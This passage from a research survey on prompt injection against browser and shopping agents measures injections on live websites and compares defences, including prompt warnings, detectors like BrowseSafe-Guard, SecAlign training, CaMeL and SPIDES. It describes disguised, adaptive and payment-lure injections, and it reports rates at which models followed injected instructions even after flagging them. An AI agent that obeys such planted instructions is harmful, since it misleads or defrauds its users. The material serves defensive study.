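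The promotional injections are the most similar to the attacks on shopping agents. Of the injections found, 1,040 promoted content or a product, 542 were requests for the AI to cite a particular source, and 502 were requests for a favourable review. Another 48 were meant to improve a job candidate's chances with software that screens applications. Only 13 were attempts to obtain secrets. Much of the academic work focuses on leaked data and hijacked accounts, but such attacks apparently made up a small share of injections on the open web at the time of the crawl.

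The injections were mostly crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common, which appeared 3,504 times, was a request for meaningless numbers. About 99% were direct attempts to replace the AI's task, the approach that did worst in TRAP and in the comparison of advertisements. When 13 models summarised pages with such injections, the success rate was at most 8% with plain text and between 0.2% and 1.1% when the model received more of the page's structure.

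However, a search for typical phrases finds crude injections, such as a text that tells the AI to drop its task, but misses disguised ones, such as a review that presents buying kettle B as part of the user's request. Researchers have found that disguised injections work much better, so the search is most likely to miss the injections that are most likely to succeed. Common Crawl also covers only public pages, not emails, private messages or most pages behind a login. One in 124,000 is therefore an estimate for one recognisable kind of injection on public pages in October 2025.

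### Pages that a working agent had read

The collection in *BrowseSafe++* is closer to what agents encounter. Chen and colleagues drew it from pages that a deployed browser agent read for its users between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. The agent's software checked these pages with a language-model classifier and 25 text patterns. The researchers took every page the classifier flagged, about 603,000, and up to 3,000 a day of those that matched a pattern. Removing duplicates left 1,092,957 pages.

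Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) then checked each page twice for an instruction meant to draw an agent away from its task. A page needed four of the six votes, so at least two models had to agree. 58,036 pages (5.3%) met this threshold.

This 5.3% is easy to misread. It is the share among pages that had already looked suspicious, and the overwhelming majority of pages that an agent reads presumably trigger neither the classifier nor a pattern. The share among all pages would be

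$$\frac{58{,}036 + m}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of different pages that the agent read and $m$ is the number of pages with an injection that never entered the sample. A count that begins with suspicious pages can supply neither. If the agent had read a billion different pages and the filters had missed nothing, the share would be 58 per million. With 100 million pages, it would be 580 per million. Any injection that fooled the first filters would raise both figures, and so would pages that matched a pattern on days when the researchers had reached their limit of 3,000.

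The judge models could also overcount or undercount attacks, for example by labelling a page's legitimate instructions as an attack. As with the reviewers of the Common Crawl matches, the count depends on a judgement about what a text is for.

The researchers had to remove private information from these pages before publishing the benchmark. A language model replaced names, addresses, brands and other identifying details with invented ones but left the injection unchanged. Human reviewers inspected about a tenth of the results. The researchers discarded pages that repeatedly failed a check, for example because the injection did not survive in all four forms of the page, which left 32,187 of the 58,036 pages. They then added 6,488 attacks from an older benchmark and gave each attacked page a clean copy for comparison.

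The collection is more varied than the one from Common Crawl, covering 12 kinds of website, 24 types of attack and 18 places on a page. The researchers often saw fake policy updates, fake verification requests and texts that tried to override the user's preferences, and added all three to their list of attack types. In 24.4% of the pairs in the finished benchmark, the injection and its page shared no language, usually because the injection was in English and the page was not. An English paragraph on a Turkish page might look odd to a person, but many models read both languages easily. As described earlier, the original texts rarely worked when the researchers replayed them on current models, so most of the people who wrote them had probably not tested them on such models.

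Both collections consist of texts placed on real sites, but they sample the web differently. The first comes from a crawler, which gives a rarely visited page the same weight as a popular one. Because an agent reads pages in response to its users' requests, the second collection is weighted towards pages people want to use. It also reflects the habits of that one agent's users, who may shop, search for jobs or read forums more than other people do.

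### Lures for payments and the number of victims

Zscaler, a security company, found injections on live websites that were meant to lure agents into making payments. Payment fraud is not among the purposes listed in the April measurement, even though that was a large crawl. Zscaler's finding shows that attackers have tried this, but it isn't evidence that any agent has paid.

To estimate the number of victims, one would need three more quantities for every page $i$ with an injection: the number of visits by agents $v_i$, the probability $e_i$ that the injected text reaches the model, and the probability $p_i$ that the agent then does what the attacker wants. The expected number of successful attacks is

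$$V = \sum_i v_i\, e_i\, p_i$$

The web measurements mainly identify which pages to include in the sum. For an injection in an HTTP header, the chance $e_i$ that the agent reads it is practically zero for most browser agents, however many copies exist. Ten thousand pages that no agent visits also add nothing to $V$. But if a single page gets 50,000 visits, and the agent has a 50% chance of reading the relevant part and a 1% chance of then obeying it, that page would produce 250 successful attacks.

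Laboratory success rates can't simply be used as the chance that an agent obeys an injection on a live website, because that chance depends on the agent's model, its safeguards and the user's request, all of which vary between visits to the same page. Removing duplicates makes sense when building a benchmark, but it also discards information about repeated visits.

Developers that run agents on their own servers could measure how often injections on live websites succeed better than anyone else, since they may have a record of the page, the user's request and the agent's next actions. Payments and altered settings would be the easiest to count. If the injection changed only the agent's answer, the record might look like an ordinary summary, and the developer would have to check the answer against the page to see that the user had been misled.

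## How defences change the success rate

A defence can act on the agent's prompt, on the page before the agent reads it, on the backbone model's weights, or on the software that decides what the agent may do. A defence can also stop the agent from completing its user's tasks, so researchers have to weigh those failures against the attacks it prevents.

Defences that did well against fixed attacks have often done worse against adaptive ones, as Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second*. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures this gap for several defences of the small model Qwen3-4B. On average, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded in 21.7% of cases and the best adaptive attack in 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

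### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is a few extra lines in the agent's prompt. Xu and colleagues tested three versions on a Gemini 1.5 agent attacked with AdvAgent. One adds a warning about injections, one puts the user's request between two random strings, and one puts the request between two similar prompts that reinforce it.

| Defence | Finance | Medicine | Housing | Cooking | Mean |
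|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Random strings | 61.6% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89.8% |
| Warning | 57.2% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.8% |
| Similar prompts on both sides | 65.6% | 93.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89.8% |

Nearly all of the fall in success rate was in finance, while every attack in housing and cooking still worked. The drop in finance, 34 to 42 percentage points, is too large to be chance, even with about 50 tasks. AdvAgent's success had also depended on the position of the injected text most in finance, so the attack may have been more fragile on those pages for reasons unrelated to their financial content.

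### Detectors and false alarms

A detector scores each page, and the agent's software blocks any page that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more injections but also blocks more harmless pages.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of small detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. They used pairs of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present, and minimised

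$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(f(x^{+}),1) + \ell(f(x^{-}),0)\big] + \lambda \log\!\big(1+e^{\,m-f(x^{+})+f(x^{-})}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the detector's score, $x^{+}$ is the attacked page, $x^{-}$ is its clean copy and $\ell$ is the usual loss for classifying one page. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, pushes the attacked page's score above the clean copy's by at least $m$. Since both pages have the same topic and layout, the detector can't succeed by learning that attacks tend to come from, say, forums.

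The table compares the text detector with general-purpose models that were only prompted to look for injections. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pages that contain an injection) and recall (the share of attacked pages that are flagged). The last column is calculated from the other published results. All figures are for HTML pages.

| Detector | F1 | Harmless pages flagged | Attacked pages missed |
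|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 25.32% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | about 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 1.41% | 89% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a model trained to detect prompt injections in web pages, has an F1 score of 92.98 to 98.29 across HTML, Markdown and the accessibility tree, and it flags 1.35% to 7.40% of harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the other models, scores 91.30 to 91.55 and flags 13.82% to 15.10%. Sonnet 5 misses almost no attacks but flags a quarter of harmless pages, while Opus 5.5 flags few harmless pages but misses a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. However, it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection as the test pages,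 which gave it an advantage over models that had only a prompt.

BrowseSafe-Guard's developers can adjust how readily it flags a page as an attack. On Markdown pages, it normally flags 7.40% of harmless pages and misses about 6% of attacks. With a higher threshold for flagging, it flags 0.88% of harmless pages but misses about 16% of attacks.

Half of the pages in this test contain an injection, so a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would on the open web. If a share $q$ of pages contains an injection, and the detector flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of harmless pages, the share of its alarms that are genuine is

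$$P = \frac{qr}{qr + (1-q)f}$$

With BrowseSafe-Guard's rates on HTML, about 99% of alarms are genuine when half of the pages contain an injection ($q = 1/2$). If only one page in 124,000 does, as in the search of Common Crawl, about 0.06% of alarms are genuine, which means about 1,700 false alarms for every genuine one. Agents may meet injections more often than a crawler does. Ordinary pages might also set off fewer alarms than the harmless pages in the test, which are copies of pages that had attracted an injection. Either difference would raise the share of genuine alarms, but most alarms would probably still be false.

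Chen and colleagues also measured how the detector affects a working agent. The detector checked pages before they reached Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which received a short notice in place of any flagged page.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections that succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Adapted injections, up to 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Adapted injections, up to 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
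| User's tasks completed on clean pages | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but few of those injections would have worked without it. Against the adapted injections in BrowseSafe-Adapt, it mostly delayed successful attacks, which is more useful to a provider that watches for repeated failures. It also caused about seven in every hundred ordinary tasks to fail. In 14 of the 862 successful attacks, the attacker achieved their goal even though the detector had blocked the page, sometimes because the goal was to disrupt the user's task.

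### Injections that contain no instruction

Detectors do much worse when an injection does not openly tell the agent what to do. In WAInjectBench, Liu and colleagues tested detectors on single passages of text. None of the detectors had been trained on attacks against web agents. The two best were PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o to judge the text, and DataSentinel, a specially trained model. Of EIA's form texts with an explicit instruction, PromptArmor caught 92% and DataSentinel caught 98%, but neither caught any of the form texts without one. On image captions, all five text detectors together caught 40% of the passages with an explicit instruction and 8% of those without.

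The five text detectors together caught only about 1% of the pop-up texts, even though all of these texts contained an explicit instruction. They caught 31% of all 991 malicious passages. Screenshot detectors caught some attacks that the text detectors missed, but they failed on most of the attacks that used invisible pixel changes.

Training detectors on web attacks helped them catch little beyond the attack used in training. A simple classifier trained on WASP's texts caught 90% of new WASP texts and none from any other attack. BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on a much wider range of attacks, but its test also covers a limited range. The *BrowseSafe++* collection included only pages with an instruction meant to draw an agent away from its task, and 96% of the injections in the finished benchmark are explicit in style. A false review saying that a kettle leaks would not qualify, and a detector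 would need information about the kettle itself to catch it.

False alarms also add up when a detector checks each passage separately. Liu and colleagues' five detectors together flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issues. An average page had 6.7 such passages, so if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless page is

$$1-(1-0.0248)^{6.7} \approx 0.155$$

On the same assumption, an agent that reads ten such pages would trigger at least one false alarm about 81% of the time. If the software stops at the first alarm, most longer tasks on such sites would fail even when there is no attack.

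### Recognising an injection and resisting it

A model can recognise an injection and still follow it. In two separate tests, Chen and colleagues had 15 models check attacked pages for injections and use the same pages to complete a user's task. The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%) the same model had flagged the page in the detection test.

Some of these flags are weak evidence that the model detected an attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 68.66% of harmless Markdown pages, so it would have flagged many of the pages that misled it even if it could not tell an attack from ordinary text. Stronger models also both flagged and followed injections, but at very different rates. Sonnet 5 did so on 19.74% of pages, Opus 5.5 on 15.83%, GPT-5.5 on 1.97% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%.

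These rates were also measured in a way that favours the attacker. The judge counted any move towards the injected instruction as a success, even a partial or failed one, and the agent's prompt included an instruction to finish everything without asking for confirmation. The original injections fully achieved their goals against Sonnet 5 in 2.05% of the tasks in the adaptive test, so most of its 19.74% success rate probably consists of small deviations.

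The gap between the tests is plausible because classifying a page involves checking for signs of an attack, while a model booking a flight is focused on the next step and has no prompt to question the page first. A backbone model's detection score is therefore a poor guide to how safely it acts. For the same reason, a separate check before each page can help even if the same model does both the check and the task. Anthropic's auto mode includes a check of this kind, though its published rates do not show how much the check contributes.

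### Training a model to prefer the user's request

Training can make the model itself less likely to obey an injection. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024, *SecAlign*) took ordinary training examples, each made of an instruction and usually some data, and inserted the instruction from one example into the data of another. They then used direct preference optimisation, which AdvAgent also uses to train its attacker, to train the model to favour a response to the original instruction over a response to the inserted one.

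Defences before SecAlign trained a model to produce the good answer but not to avoid the bad one. An optimised attack still succeeded more than half the time against StruQ, one of these earlier defences. Against SecAlign, none of the hand-written attacks tested succeeded, and the optimised ones usually succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Those tests covered single answers. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B and found that the model became almost useless as an agent. In training, SecAlign had always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which is often the user's own request when an agent starts work.

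The new dataset places about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning of the data and uses answers that the model itself wrote before the training. Another model wrote the answers in the older dataset, so training on it also taught a different and often worse style. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, user's tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
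| AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP, user's tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP, agent diverted | 20.2% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| WASP, attacker's goal completed | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| GCG attacks on single answers | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign got a perfect security score on AgentDojo because the agent hardly did anything. Meta-SecAlign's higher completion rate on the same benchmark is specific to this Llama model, which often failed to call its tools or called them in loops before the training. On Qwen3.6-27B, the same training lowered completion from 89.7% to 87.6% and attack success from 26.7% to 2.2%. The Qwen result is probably a better guide to the training's usual effect.

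On WASP, the agent was diverted in 17 of 84 cases before training and one after, which is a convincing fall. Completed attacks fell from two to none, which could easily be chance. The agent also completed fewer of the user's tasks after training, apparently one fewer out of 37.

Meta-SecAlign remains vulnerable despite its training. GCG, which had access to the model's weights, succeeded in almost half of the cases. The near-target injections described earlier also worked far better against this model than the benchmark's fixed injections.

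### Training against an attacker that learns

SecAlign's inserted instructions stay the same throughout training. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, October 2026) instead let the tasks, the attacks and the agent develop together. The agent, a small Qwen3.5-4B model, was trained inside a world model. This is a language model that predicts how a page will look after each action, so tasks and attacks can be invented without building a website for each one.

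Training has two stages. In the first, another model writes tasks for the agent and earns a reward based on

$$q(p) = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. A task that the agent always or never completes earns nothing, so the tasks become harder as the agent improves. In the second stage, an attacking model inserts one injection into a copy of a run that had succeeded. It earns a reward only if the run now fails, so it gets no credit for mistakes that the agent would have made anyway. The agent then trains on new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and clean tasks.

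The table shows how many of 150 form-filling tasks the agent completed in the world model. Kimi-K3 is a much stronger model that was not used in the training.

| | Before training | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.89% | 79.33% | 81.33% |
| Attackers from the training | 48.07% | 54.34% | 57.48% |
| Kimi-K3 as the attacker | 23.00% | Not tested | 30.72% |

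This defence increased the number of tasks the agent completed, both with and without attacks. But two thirds of the gain against the training attackers came in the first stage, before training included any injections, so some of the agent's robustness may be general skill at filling in forms. When Hashmi and colleagues skipped the first stage, the agent still reached 57.04% under attack, so neither stage seems essential for robustness. Against Kimi-K3, the trained agent still failed in more than two thirds of tasks.

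These rates measure how often the agent completed the user's task, not how often attacks succeeded, so they don't distinguish an agent that obeyed an injection from one that was merely confused by it. A language model judged each run, and its verdicts seem generous. Before training, the agent completed 74.89% of tasks by this measure but only 25.56% in a real browser with a strict check of the submitted form. Completion in the browser rose to 44.44% after the first stage of training, but Hashmi and colleagues tested attacks only in the world model.

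### Separating the plan from the page

Prompts, detectors and training make an agent less likely to obey an injection. Some researchers instead try to design the software so that the agent cannot obey one. Chow and colleagues describe CaMeL, a design for agents that call tools, in which a language model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside data. The program then runs step by step, and outside text can only fill its variables. If the program needs to interpret that text, it uses a second model that has no tools.

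For the kettle, the program might collect the products under $40, have the second model score each one's reviews, and buy the product with the highest score. A review can't make the program change the account's email address, because the program has no step that does this. But a review can still lead the second model to give kettle B the highest score, for example by praising it, and the program will then buy B. Chow and colleagues call this outcome manipulation and say their design doesn't prevent it.

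*AutoDojo* (2026) found that CaMeL reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on tool-using agents to single digits, but that defences this effective often substantially reduced the number of tasks agents completed. Websites pose a further problem, because the program's author has to know in advance what can be done on them. Chow and colleagues hand-wrote a documented interface for each site in their test and built an agent, Baya, that uses these interfaces to plan. WASP's injections never diverted Baya, and it completed 77.8% of 581 ordinary tasks, compared with 55.1% for an agent with only a browser and 66.7% for one that could also call the sites' programming interfaces.

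Baya was slower than the browser agent, averaging 327 seconds per task compared with 60. Somebody also has to prepare the interface for every site, and the agent can't do anything that the interface leaves out. Nor can it handle a request such as "do whatever my boss's email says", where the steps depend on text that it must not obey. According to an earlier analysis that Chow and colleagues cite, the benchmark contains no tasks of this kind, so the 77.8% does not reflect that limit.

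Further restricting what the model that reads untrusted text can pass to the model that acts offers more protection. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a shopping agent whose acting model receives information from reviews only as whole numbers, which cannot carry an instruction. This stopped every injection in the test. It did not lower the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks, but that rate was only 21.8% without the defence. A dishonest review could presumably still change the numbers.

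### Permissions and confirmation

Software can also limit an agent's actions, regardless of how the agent chose them. In ceLLMate, a site's operator lists which web requests correspond to which actions, and the software blocks requests that the user's task does not need. An agent shopping for a kettle could then place an order but not change a password. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIDES* that such a system does not check whether malicious text influenced an action that it allows. An attacker could therefore still influence which kettle the agent buys.

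SPIDES tracks whether untrusted text may have influenced the agent. Site operators label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and state who may see it. The agent sees a placeholder instead of a review or a saved card number. It can ask to read the hidden text, but once it has read a review, the software treats everything it does next as influenced by untrusted text. The agent must then get the user's approval before it clicks or submits anything on a site where the user might have an account.

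Zverev, Kim and colleagues tested defences on 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates the model's output whenever untrusted text has reached the model. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, 4.6% to 6.8% succeeded against the content masking of Nikolić and colleagues, and 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, which asks for approval only when data moves between sites. Real models resist some injections, so these rates show how many attacks would succeed if the defence were the only protection.

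SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and with every model it completed more than content masking did. But the guarantee depends on correct labels, and the researchers had to build their own websites to get them. On a site without labels, SPIDES would have to either treat everything as untrusted or trust the reviews along with the rest.

When the researchers extended the other two defences to give the same guarantees, SPIDES still completed more tasks, with up to eight approvals allowed per task. Having to give eight approvals to buy a kettle would remove much of the reason for using an agent. Approvals also help only if the user can spot the problem. A request to send a card number to an unknown site should look suspicious, but many people would accept a request to buy kettle B for $38 because it matches what they asked for.
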